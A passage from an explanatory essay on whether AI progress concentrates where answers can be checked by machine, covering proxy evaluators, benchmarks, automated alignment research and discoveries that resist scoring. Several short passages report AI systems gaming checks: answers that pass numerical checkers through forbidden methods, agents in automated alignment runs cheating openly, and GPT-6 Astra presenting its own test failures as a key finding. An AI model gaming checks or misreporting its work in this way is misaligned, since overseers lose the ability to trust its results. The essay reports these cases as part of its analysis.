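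The "real" tests in these experiments were simulations. For the battery task, a program simulated 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures and then estimated the battery's lifetime from its early wear. The proxies therefore learned to predict the simulator's results. Janus corrects differences between a proxy and the simulator, but if the simulator models batteries incorrectly, the proxies will learn the same error.

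People also wrote the scoring formulas. In the network task, losing one percentage point of the traffic lowers the score as much as losing two percentage points of throughput, and a different ratio would favour different programs.

### Cost, delay and error

The five substitutes fail at different points, and their errors are measured on different scales, so the table gives the most informative figure for each.

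| Method | What a judgement takes | Error | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge (AI Scientist) | Six responses from a language model | Accepted 52% of the papers that a conference had rejected | The subject, and which ideas, experiments and drafts to keep |
| Tournament (Co-Scientist) | Many comparisons, in a run of up to days | The top answer was wrong for 22% of exam questions | The goal, and which drugs to test |
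| Existing data (Kosmos) | Up to 12 hours for a whole run | 42% of interpretations were inaccurate | The objective, the dataset, and which findings matter |
| New experiment (leukaemia cells) | Three to four days with the drug | Accurate for the cells, uncertain for patients | Which cells to use, and what the result means |
| Proxy evaluator (Janus) | A short program, plus occasional real tests | Needs 17–83% fewer real tests, but inherits the simulator's errors | The scoring formula and the simulator |

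A judgement that takes few resources can filter candidates for one that takes more, as in AlphaEvolve's evaluation cascades, but it can reject good candidates and pass bad ones. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are correct, and an AI judge errs on them at the same rates as the Automated Reviewer did on papers in the test of different prompts. With the standard prompt, about 470 hypotheses would pass, including 42 or 43 of the correct ones. The laboratory would avoid more than half of its tests, but 91% of the tests it still ran would fail.

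With the instruction to reject when uncertain, only about 200 hypotheses would pass, 15% of them correct. But the laboratory would never test about 20 of the 50 correct hypotheses. The lenient prompt is probably better if a test takes an afternoon, but if it takes a year, the laboratory may have to accept losing those hypotheses.

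## Does AI progress cluster where answers can be checked by machine?

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the theorem-proving systems of 2026 made their discoveries in fields where a program can check an answer exactly. Research agents, which must rely on AI judges and slow experiments, have more modest results so far. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, offers an explanation in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The law is that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

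The law starts from the observation that checking an answer and finding it can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. A new diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, takes seconds to propose and years to test. According to Wei, a task suits AI training to the extent that it has five properties:

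1. **Objective truth.** Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. **Fast to verify.** Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. **Scalable to verify.** A computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. **Low noise.** The verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. **Continuous reward.** It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei's example of a problem with all five properties is packing eleven hexagons. The diet example fails on speed, and it fails on noise because study participants don't always follow the diet.

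Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a shorter list in *Verifiability*, based on whether an AI system can practise a task. The task must be *resettable* (a new attempt can start from the beginning), *efficient* (many attempts are possible) and *rewardable* (an automated process can reward each attempt). The last two largely overlap with Wei's list, but resettability is an additional requirement. For example, an election has an objective result within days, but a campaign team can't rerun it to find out which speeches helped.

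Researchers can test whether AI improves faster on tasks that are easier to check, but not whether the improvement is proportional to verifiability, because neither list includes a unit for measuring verifiability.

People can also make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of tests for a program. This is the kind of preparation Simon described, and people are most likely to do it for tasks they want AI to perform. That will make it hard to separate the effect of easy checking on AI progress from the effect of demand.

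### Training and search

Arguments about verifier's law often merge the claim that checking answers makes training work with the claim that it makes a search on a single problem work.

| | Training | Search on one problem |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | The check rewards good attempts at many problems, and training changes the model to produce more like them | The check picks out the best attempts at one problem, while the model stays the same |
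| What needs a check | A large supply of practice problems | The problem itself |
| Example | AlphaProof's practice on millions of formal statements | FunSearch, whose model had no extra training on its problems |

A task can meet one requirement without the other. Thousands of physics exercises have answer keys, so a company can train a model on them, but a physicist with a new question has no answer key to guide a search. Wei describes AlphaEvolve's problems as cases where the training set and the test set are the same. In ordinary machine learning, this is a mistake, because a model should do well on problems it has not seen. But when an unsolved problem matters in its own right, a method for solving it does not have to work on other problems.

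The full argument from checking to clustered progress has four steps:

1. A fast, reliable check makes training or search much more effective than it would otherwise be.
2. Skills that a model learns from checked tasks carry over only partly to unchecked ones.
3. Some fields have far more checkable work than others.
4. Therefore AI progresses faster in those fields.

Few people would dispute that fields differ, but the evidence on the power of checks and on transfer is more mixed. Even if the argument is sound, it may explain only part of the pattern, which could also come from how people measure progress or from other things that mathematics and programming have in common.

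### Factoring is easy to check

Some answers are easy to check but hard to find. You can check that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying. You can check the factors of a number with hundreds of digits the same way, but finding them can take so much computing that much of the internet's encryption relies on the difficulty.

A wrong guess about the factors of 8,051 gives little help with the next guess. The product 73 × 109 is 7,957, which is only 94 away from the target, but neither factor is right. The guess 83 × 89 includes a correct factor, 83, yet its product is 7,387, which is 664 away. A search that kept the closer guess would discard the one with a correct factor.

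Wei's narrower forecast is that within the next few years AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties on his list. Factoring lacks one of these, continuous reward, so it doesn't count against that forecast. It does count against the broader claim that AI will solve any problem that is solvable and easy to verify. Both versions also depend on how "solvable" is defined. If people conclude that a problem was unsolvable whenever AI fails on it, no failure can count against either version.

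Information theory gives a way to measure the difficulty. If an attempt passes a test with probability p, the verdict provides on average

−p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

bits of information. When half of all attempts pass, this is one bit. When one in a thousand passes, it is about 0.011 bits, and when one in a million passes, about 0.00002. A perfect check is thus almost useless to a model that nearly always fails.

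Wei answers that averaging pass-or-fail verdicts over many problems produces a continuous score. For example, a model that solves 35 of 100 problems is better than one that solves 30. This works for training as long as the model can solve some of the problems, but it doesn't work for search on a single unsolved problem, where every attempt so far has scored zero. AlphaProof addresses this by training on easier variants of a hard problem, some of which it can solve.

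### Open problems with automatic checkers

Problems that people have not solved, but whose answers a program can check, are a good test of how much AI can achieve with automated checking. Wang and colleagues tested models on 103 unsolved problems and ten with known solutions, which they included to calibrate the difficulty. The best model they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved seven of the ten and six of the 103. Both groups had the same kind of checker, so the drop from 70% to 6% must be due to the difficulty of the problems.

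One of the 103 problems is to find seven rows of six whole numbers, with the largest number as small as possible. Each row starts at 0 and rises, and no difference between two numbers in the same row may be repeated anywhere in the table. Each row has 15 differences, so the table has 105 different ones, and its largest number must be at least 105. The best published table reaches 112. A program can instantly check a proposed table whose largest number is 111, but the check gives no guidance on where to look for one.

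Another problem asks for three ten-by-ten grids filled with the digits 0 to 9. Each digit must appear once in every row and column, and overlaying any two grids must produce all 100 pairs of digits. Nobody knew whether three such grids exist. The check is pass or fail, so a solver gets no credit for coming close.

These results reflect the models' unaided ability more than search, because each model had essentially one attempt per problem. Stronger models have since come out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished research-level problems whose answers a program can check. But FrontierMath's creators already knew those answers, so the score does not show how the model would do on the 103 problems.

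The checkers could also pass invalid answers. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it produced 50 answers that matched the correct number but used forbidden methods, such as numerical integration where the problem asked for an exact formula. Another language model had to read the code to catch these. Wang and colleagues point out that judging answers by numerical agreement alone would have greatly overstated what the models can do.

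In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) used Lean instead. They collected 110 problems that were resolved in 2026 and 90 that were still open, found, adapted or wrote a formal statement of each, and tested seven AI agents on a selection of 50. Without access to the literature, each agent solved between zero and seven of the 40 resolved problems in the selection. Most of these successes came from three problems that people had solved with short constructions. With access to the live web, the best agent solved 27, but nearly always after downloading the published solution. No agent solved an open problem that had no published solution. Some of the strongest agents stopped working on hard problems long before their time ran out.

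Yet AI systems had produced the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 resolved problems in the full collection. So one group of AI systems failed on many of the problems that another group solved, under the same definition of success. The labs that solved them probably used stronger models and much more computing than Yao and colleagues' standard budget allowed. They also had thousands of problems to choose from, and the collection includes only those that somebody solved.

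The timing of those 55 solutions supports the same conclusion. Fourteen came in the first half of 2026 and 41 between July and September, yet proofs were no easier to check in September than in January. The change in the models must therefore explain the timing, although ease of checking can help explain why the gains came in mathematics.

### Which progress gets measured?

Wei's main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved them. But Wei also says that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would struggle to become popular. If so, people would see most progress on checkable tasks even if AI were improving equally at everything.

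Suppose AI improves by the same amount on 100 tasks, and a program can check the answers to 60 of them. If researchers build benchmarks for 50 of the checkable tasks and five of the others, 91% of the measured improvements will be on checkable tasks, compared with 60% of all improvements.

Noisy grading is a further distortion, and it alone will make progress on tasks without an objective truth look slow. Suppose a model has to pick the better of two essays, and its accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. If every label in the benchmark is correct, its score rises by 30 points. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the model gets credit for some of its mistakes and loses credit for some of its correct choices, so its score rises by only 15 points, from 55% to 70%.

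Commercial value also affects what people measure. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark limited to fields where they expect the most advanced models to have the greatest impact. It includes chip design, finance and law but leaves out government and real estate. This is sensible for tracking the leading models, but such a benchmark can't show whether AI is improving at the work it leaves out.

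### Data, digital work and demand

Programming is easier to check than most work, but it also has an enormous supply of public examples, takes place on a computer, and is worth a great deal to the companies that train models. Any of these could have produced fast progress. Kinds of work that have some of the advantages and lack others are more informative:

| Work | Exact machine check | Many examples to learn from | Takes place on a computer | Strong commercial demand |
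|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | For part of the work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs in Lean | Yes | Few | Yes | Little |
| Summarizing documents | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developing battery materials | Yes, but slow | Few | Only in part | Yes |

Lean is the best evidence that checking matters. AlphaProof had few human proofs to learn from, but it made up for this by practising on millions of statements, which was possible because Lean could check its proofs.

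Summarization is the best case against the idea that AI progress clusters where machines can check answers. No program can tell exactly whether a summary is good, but language models learned to write useful ones from large amounts of text and people's ratings. Plentiful examples can evidently replace an exact check, at least up to the standard of the examples. For discovery, the most important difference may be that a check can reward a solution nobody has found before, whereas a model that learns only by imitation has no obvious way to go far beyond the people it imitates.

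The rival explanation hardest to separate from machine checking is that AI progresses faster on digital tasks. Wei attributes AI's slower progress in the physical world to slower iteration, and a battery test is slow because it is physical. In practice, "digital" and "fast to verify" therefore often describe the same tasks.

The companies' priorities matter too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Both companies can use automatic checks in both fields, so the different order probably reflects what each chose to train on, though gaps of a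 few points are small. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar profile in November, when Kan and colleagues ranked it first overall but found it weak at software engineering.

### Do skills carry over to unchecked tasks?

Karpathy expects only limited transfer from checkable tasks to other tasks. If everything a model learned from checkable tasks carried over, training on mathematics would also improve its judgment of research questions, and progress would not cluster. Tasks that can't be checked have to depend on imitation or on generalization that developers can only hope for, and he names creative and strategic work among those that lag.

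A participant in the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on using AI to make AI safe, argues that much of ordinary science depends on conceptual work, such as asking whether an experiment measures what it is supposed to measure, and that feedback from experiments and proofs would make a model good at this only by luck. The argument is less pessimistic about the market, because companies that want to sell an AI scientist will have a strong reason to find another way to teach it this kind of work.

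Models can carry skills to unfamiliar tasks when those tasks have a score. According to R&D World, when ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of unfamiliar games, appeared, every leading system scored below 1%, although people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model keep notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its earlier reasoning. With the second set-up, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Because a program can restart and score the games, the result shows transfer from one kind of checkable task to another.

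Evidence about unscored work is mostly opinion. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the use of AI, asked Claude Fable 5.2 for the most impressive thing it could make to accompany an article. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick judged the resulting video, made from a single prompt, to be at the level of a human expert. Mollick still finds the model well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but the gaps are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors. One person's reaction to one video is weak evidence against the idea that AI's creative work has not improved.

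### Alignment research with a score

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, includes both scored and unscored work. Anthropic's fellowship programme published one study of each kind in August 2026.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and inventing facts. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed a new one and wrote a short paper on it. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate evaluator then scored the model, and the agents shared the result.

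The score is based on the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each benchmark:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 91%, for instance, has closed 51 of the 60 missing points, or 85% of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored 0 overall. The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks.

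The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The gains also appeared on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the improved models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

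These numbers make the agents' advantage as researchers look larger than it is, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods, so it is partly due to luck. The human researchers never learned their scores and could not revise their ideas. The comparison therefore measures the value of having a score as much as the quality of the ideas, so it is quite good evidence for the claim about search.

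Another part of the study supports that interpretation. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. When an agent can test an idea in half an hour and drop it if it fails, a good starting point apparently matters less.

An earlier project had a similar result with a different score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 1 meant the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, and outperformed a human-tuned baseline.

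The quality of the score still limits what such projects can achieve. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that agents sometimes cheated openly and that the metrics often failed to capture the intent of the task. Researchers who read through a run's hundreds of changes often misunderstood what had happened.

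### Alignment research without a score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge which research proposals are worth pursuing before anyone runs the experiments. Each model had to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and the correct answer was the one that experienced researchers preferred.

To get reliable answers, researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Estimated agreement among researchers was 53% before the discussions and 77% on the final set.

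The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so this is only marginally better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Little of what those models had learned from scored tasks seems to have carried over to this one.

Some of the failure may come from how models compare proposals that answer the same question. Fable 5 got 69% of 74 pairs right when the two proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about four of the remaining 18 right. Someone guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how closely each proposal answers the question when both answer the same one. A different prompt might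 correct that. They also think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

The test may also have given the researchers and models too little time. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might improve both the labels and the models' choices. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar skill on a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. However, its labels come from reviewers' soundness scores, and conference reviewers often disagree.

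The contrast between the two August studies fits verifier's law, but it is not a clean test because the agents that reduced alignment failures could run experiments for two days, while the models in TASTE had to predict a proposal's value from its text. The agents might have been just as bad at predicting which of their own 150 methods would work, but they didn't need to be good at it because they could learn from the evaluator afterwards which ones did.

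Handing research to AI agents could be dangerous when nobody can score the results well. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that doing so could produce seriously misleading evidence that an AI system is safe, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

### Grading real work by hand

Few benchmarks test work that can't be scored automatically, so one alternative is to give models ordinary work and have people grade it. Epoch AI did this with 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and held the models to the standard it expects from an employee (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

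In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best of the six models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that called for judgment. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. The code ran without trouble, but GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted the results.

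AI sometimes progressed even on tasks where answers could not be checked by machine. No exact test can decide whether a chart is acceptable, but Epoch had to remove a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. On a harder design task, the same model crowded so much information into a graphic that it no longer communicated well.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's real tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. Neither met the employee standard on any task. The index evidently misses abilities that matter at work, as one would expect if benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade.

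The November result also complicates the idea that progress lags on work without automatic scoring. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average rose from 65% to 82% in about a month on work that people graded. The sample is small, and the improvement could have come mainly from the better-defined parts of the tasks.

Even in a checkable field like programming, tests don't cover all of the work. A program can pass every test and still be badly organised, or written in a way that makes later changes harder.

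### What would separate checking from its rivals?

The evidence supports a narrower claim than verifier's law. A fast check that measures partial success makes further improvement much easier, in both training and search, if the model can already make some progress on the task. The automated alignment researchers are an example. A check does little for a model that always fails, as with factoring, and progress is possible without one if there are enough examples or human ratings. Nobody has yet measured how much of the concentration of progress in mathematics and programming is due to checking, and how much to data, demand or the work being digital.

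An experiment could measure the effect on training by withholding a check at random:

1. Choose a large number of different kinds of task that a program can check.
2. Train one model with the check on a random half of them. On the other half, spend the same amount of computing on worked examples, with no check.
3. Train a second model on worked examples for all of them.
4. Test both models on every kind of task, using the checks that were hidden during training.

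Because checks are assigned at random, the two halves should be about equal in commercial value, available data and difficulty. Suppose the second model scores 40% on everything, while the first scores 70% on the tasks with a check and 55% on the others. Then a 15-point improvement carried over to unchecked tasks, and the check added another 15 points on the tasks that had it. If results vary between kinds of task with a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% probability would take about 63 kinds of task in each half. Epoch's 11 tasks are far too few.

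An experiment like *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by the AI evaluation organisation METR, could test search. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, and METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had the same task, so differences between fields can't explain the result.

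METR's task has an exact score, the running time, so the pilot can't show whether Fable 5, the newer model, would help as much without one. In a larger version, researchers could also randomly choose who may measure the running time during the eight hours, then time everyone's final program. If Fable 5's advantage almost disappeared among people who couldn't take measurements, that would be strong evidence that its benefit depends on the score. If the advantage stayed the same, the model's better judgment would be the more likely explanation.

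Both experiments need a hidden check to grade the results, so they can only cover tasks that have one. Experts who did not know which model had done the work would have to grade the choice of a research question, and their disagreements would make any real difference between the models harder to detect.

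## What kinds of discovery resist being scored?

Choosing a research question lacks a usable score, and other kinds of work lack one for different reasons. Sometimes more time, money or computing would make scoring possible, but sometimes no amount would be enough, for example because people don't agree on what an evaluator should measure.

| What is missing | Example | Would more resources supply it? |
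|---|---|---|
| An agreed criterion | Deciding which question is important | No, people have to choose one |
| A fast, repeatable test | Finding a diet that prolongs life | Partly, but some waiting is unavoidable |
| An accurate model of the world | Designing a roof in a simulator | Mostly, unless the discovery contradicts the theory behind the simulator |
| A score that rises as the search gets closer | Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Often, because other methods can work without one |
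| A criterion that stays the same | Designing a house | Partly, but people have to settle conflicts |

### Do citations measure importance?

A program can score a game of Go, but not the invention of Go. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, uses this example in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* to describe what AI systems still can't do. One could score a new game by waiting twenty years and counting how many people play it. The scientific equivalent is to count how often later papers cite a paper.

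In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict which of two papers had more citations. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations than the other. They rewarded the model for choosing the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The best version was right on 82.7% of the test pairs, up from 69.7% before training, and did equally well on papers published after the training period. An answer counted as right only if the model chose correctly with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

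This looks much better than the 60% agreement with safety researchers that the best model reached in TASTE. But two published papers with very different citation counts are probably easier to tell apart than two untested proposals.

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over an unlimited future, but they can count only those it has received so far. Suppose one paper gets 20 citations a year for two years and then none, while another gets 2 a year for two years and then 30 a year. After two years the first leads by 40 to 4, but after five the second leads by 94 to 40. A model trained on the early counts would learn to prefer the first paper. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss papers whose influence comes late.

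A new concept with no immediate use would also do badly if judged by early citations. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, which introduces a benchmark called TastyBench, ranks papers by how quickly their citations grow. It defends this measure because citation growth favours practical efficiency improvements that many other projects can use right away.

A model can predict a paper's citations without assessing whether the paper is correct. In *ForeCite* (2025), a model's ranking of papers by monthly citation rate had a correlation of 0.826 with the actual ranking, but the model relied heavily on titles and abstracts. An abstract rarely reveals a fault such as the duplicated test data in the AI Scientist's workshop paper.

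These weaknesses become more serious when the prediction serves as a reward. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) trains a model to generate ideas that a second model predicts will be highly cited. Tong and colleagues base the reward on comparisons. Their generator proposes several follow-ups to a paper, and the citation judge compares every pair. Each idea's reward is the fraction of the other ideas it beats, so an idea that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7.

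After this training, the larger generator's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time, according to a panel of three language models. Training with an ordinary model as the judge, without any citation data, achieved 73.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on citations. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the results don't show whether they would lead to good research.

Expert preference has a different weakness, which is that making the labels more reliable can remove the cases where good judgment would be most valuable. TASTE includes only clear-cut comparisons. Baig and colleagues found that some of the researchers' original disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but others were about how well a technique would work. Leaving out the comparisons they disagreed on for that reason makes the labels more reliable, but those are the cases that most need good judgment.

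Averaging experts' scores can penalize unusual ideas. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 9, 9 and 2 and another 7, 7 and 7. The second has the higher average, 7 to 6.7, although two of the three reviewers preferred the first. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, discuss averaging as one explanation for why funding agencies tend to choose incremental projects over radical ones.

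Citations measure attention, and expert scores measure current opinion. Both help discard weak proposals, but neither measures importance. If importance means a project's effect on later science, measuring it also requires knowing what would have happened without the project, and there is no way to find that out.

### Scoring a new theory

Theories make predictions that can be scored, but rival theories can fit the same data. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the travel times of light along two perpendicular paths. Physicists expected a difference if the Earth was moving through the ether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light, but the experiment found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz reconciled the ether with this result by proposing that objects moving through it get shorter in the direction of travel.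 At the Earth's speed of 30 kilometres a second, a shortening of five parts in a billion is enough to cancel the expected difference. Einstein's special relativity does without the ether and predicts the same result, so both theories would have scored the same on this experiment.

The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan suggests also scoring a theory's simplicity and the range of things it explains. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes an experiment in which Mullainathan's team gave an AI model data from several virtual planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. A score for range would favour one law that covered every system. But more computing can't determine how much accuracy to give up for a simpler theory.

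*The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes a score that penalizes a theory for violating the principles of well-tested physics. A score based on the physics of 1900 would have strongly disfavoured general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity. If the score is based on special relativity, it penalizes Newton's theory instead and gives general relativity a bonus for explaining why the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass on which gravity acts. The score can be useful while the accepted principles are sound, but a revolutionary theory contradicts some of them.

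Unfinished concepts are even harder to score. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* reconstructs Einstein's path to the relativity of time and includes concepts that were necessary steps but not yet physically correct. An evaluator that required every step to be correct would have rejected them. FunSearch also keeps some weak candidates because they may lead to better ones. Its evaluator soon shows which ones did, but finding this out for a scientific concept can take decades.

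### What surrogate measures gain and lose

Directly testing how the bison-and-broccoli diet in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* affects long-term health would take years. Researchers could instead score the diet by a proxy, such as cholesterol after six weeks.

Even a fairly poor surrogate can be useful because it allows many more tests. Suppose the long-term benefits of possible diets follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A research group can afford either perfectly accurate trials of three diets or six-week tests of 1,000. The best of three diets has an expected benefit of about 0.85. If the six-week results have a correlation of 0.5 with long-term benefit, the diet that scores best out of 1,000 has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 3.24, or about 1.6. The six-week tests are the better choice whenever the correlation is above about 0.26.

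But the correlation may not hold for the diets a search selects. A diet that makes people lose water will score very well if the surrogate is weight after one week. Janus corrects its proxies with real tests during the search, but if each test took five years, it could make only six rounds of corrections in thirty years.

Money helps with some of this, because it pays for larger trials, which give clearer results, and for running several at once. But however much researchers spend, they can't find out within a year what a diet does over thirty years.

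Some events, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs, can't be rerun. The theory that an asteroid caused that extinction implied there should be a large crater of the right age, and geologists later identified one in Mexico. Evidence like this can strongly support a theory, but it turns up far too rarely to guide a search through thousands of candidates.

### Designs that work only in a simulator

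Simulators are faster than real tests, but any errors in them affect the score. Simon observed that even an architect's models fall far short of predicting how the finished building will behave. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and nobody predicted that New York's air would change the colour of the Seagram Building.

A search can turn a small omission in its evaluator into a serious fault in the design. Suppose a simulator scores roofs on their cost and on how well they keep a house dry, but its rain always falls straight down. Overhanging eaves then add to the cost without keeping the simulated house any drier, so the search will remove them, and the walls of the real house will get soaked in the first windy storm.

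Simon's remedy was feedback. A robot can't represent every detail of a room or predict the exact effect of each action, but it can revise its model whenever something unexpected happens. Simon contrasted such a robot with Terry Winograd's program for moving simulated toy blocks, which had a complete description of their world. Anything it proved about the blocks was true, so it never had to revise its model.

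For buildings, better simulators and more real tests can reduce these errors, so the obstacle is mostly cost. But more computing does not help if a discovery would contradict the theory the simulator is based on. Mercury's orbit, for example, rotates about 43 arcseconds (just over a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity accounts for the difference, but a simulator based on Newton's theory would count the correct prediction as an error.

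### When the score has no slope

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues wrote that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions already within reach of current mathematics that need the right combination of standard ideas. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that require deep new insights, and imagined using its failures to label some problems "AlphaEvolve-hard".

The Riemann hypothesis illustrates why raising a score may not help. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. An obvious score is the number of zeros that a program has confirmed to be on that line. Computers have confirmed trillions, but there are infinitely many, so the count could rise forever without bringing anyone closer to a proof.

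The AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis in 2026 shows that AI can contribute to such a discovery without a useful numerical score. As far as outsiders can tell, the AI systems behind the major proofs of 2026 worked mainly by constructing arguments. The judgment about AlphaEvolve still seems right for systems that depend on improving a score, so the limit seems to apply to that method of search rather than to AI in general.

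Mullainathan sees conceptual progress in another result, from May, when an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős. According to 张, Mullainathan points out that the system introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute force, though it also drew on ideas already in the literature.

Physics may have the same problem with its data. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that Einstein could not have found general relativity by looking for patterns in observations, because too few of them conflicted with Newton's theory. Einstein also could not have deduced the theory's axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy concludes that the discovery required *abduction*, the invention of a new explanation, and that language models are structurally incapable of it.

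The history supports Zahavy's account of the data better than it supports the conclusion about language models. A lack of data makes it hard to recognize the right axioms, but it doesn't prevent a model from proposing them. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) discusses Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. This assumption had no place in classical mechanics, so a search limited to classical theories could not have reached it. A language model's search space does include the assumption, because the model can write it down, but the model still needs a reason to take it more seriously than the many others it could propose.

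### Simon's architect

An evaluator normally stays the same throughout a search, but in Simon's example of designing a house, the requirements emerge as the architect works. The client provides some needs and a budget, which are not enough to tell a good design from a bad one. When designing the heating, for example, the architect thinks of the requirement that it must keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside.

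Simon thought design was still within the reach of computers. At any moment, the architect is working on a fairly well-structured piece of the problem, such as the heating. Then a memory, a handbook or a specialist supplies a new requirement, and the problem changes. Simon outlined a program that alternates in the same way between solving a problem and revising it. He described the work as well structured "in the small" but ill structured "in the large", and saw no need for a new kind of problem solving.

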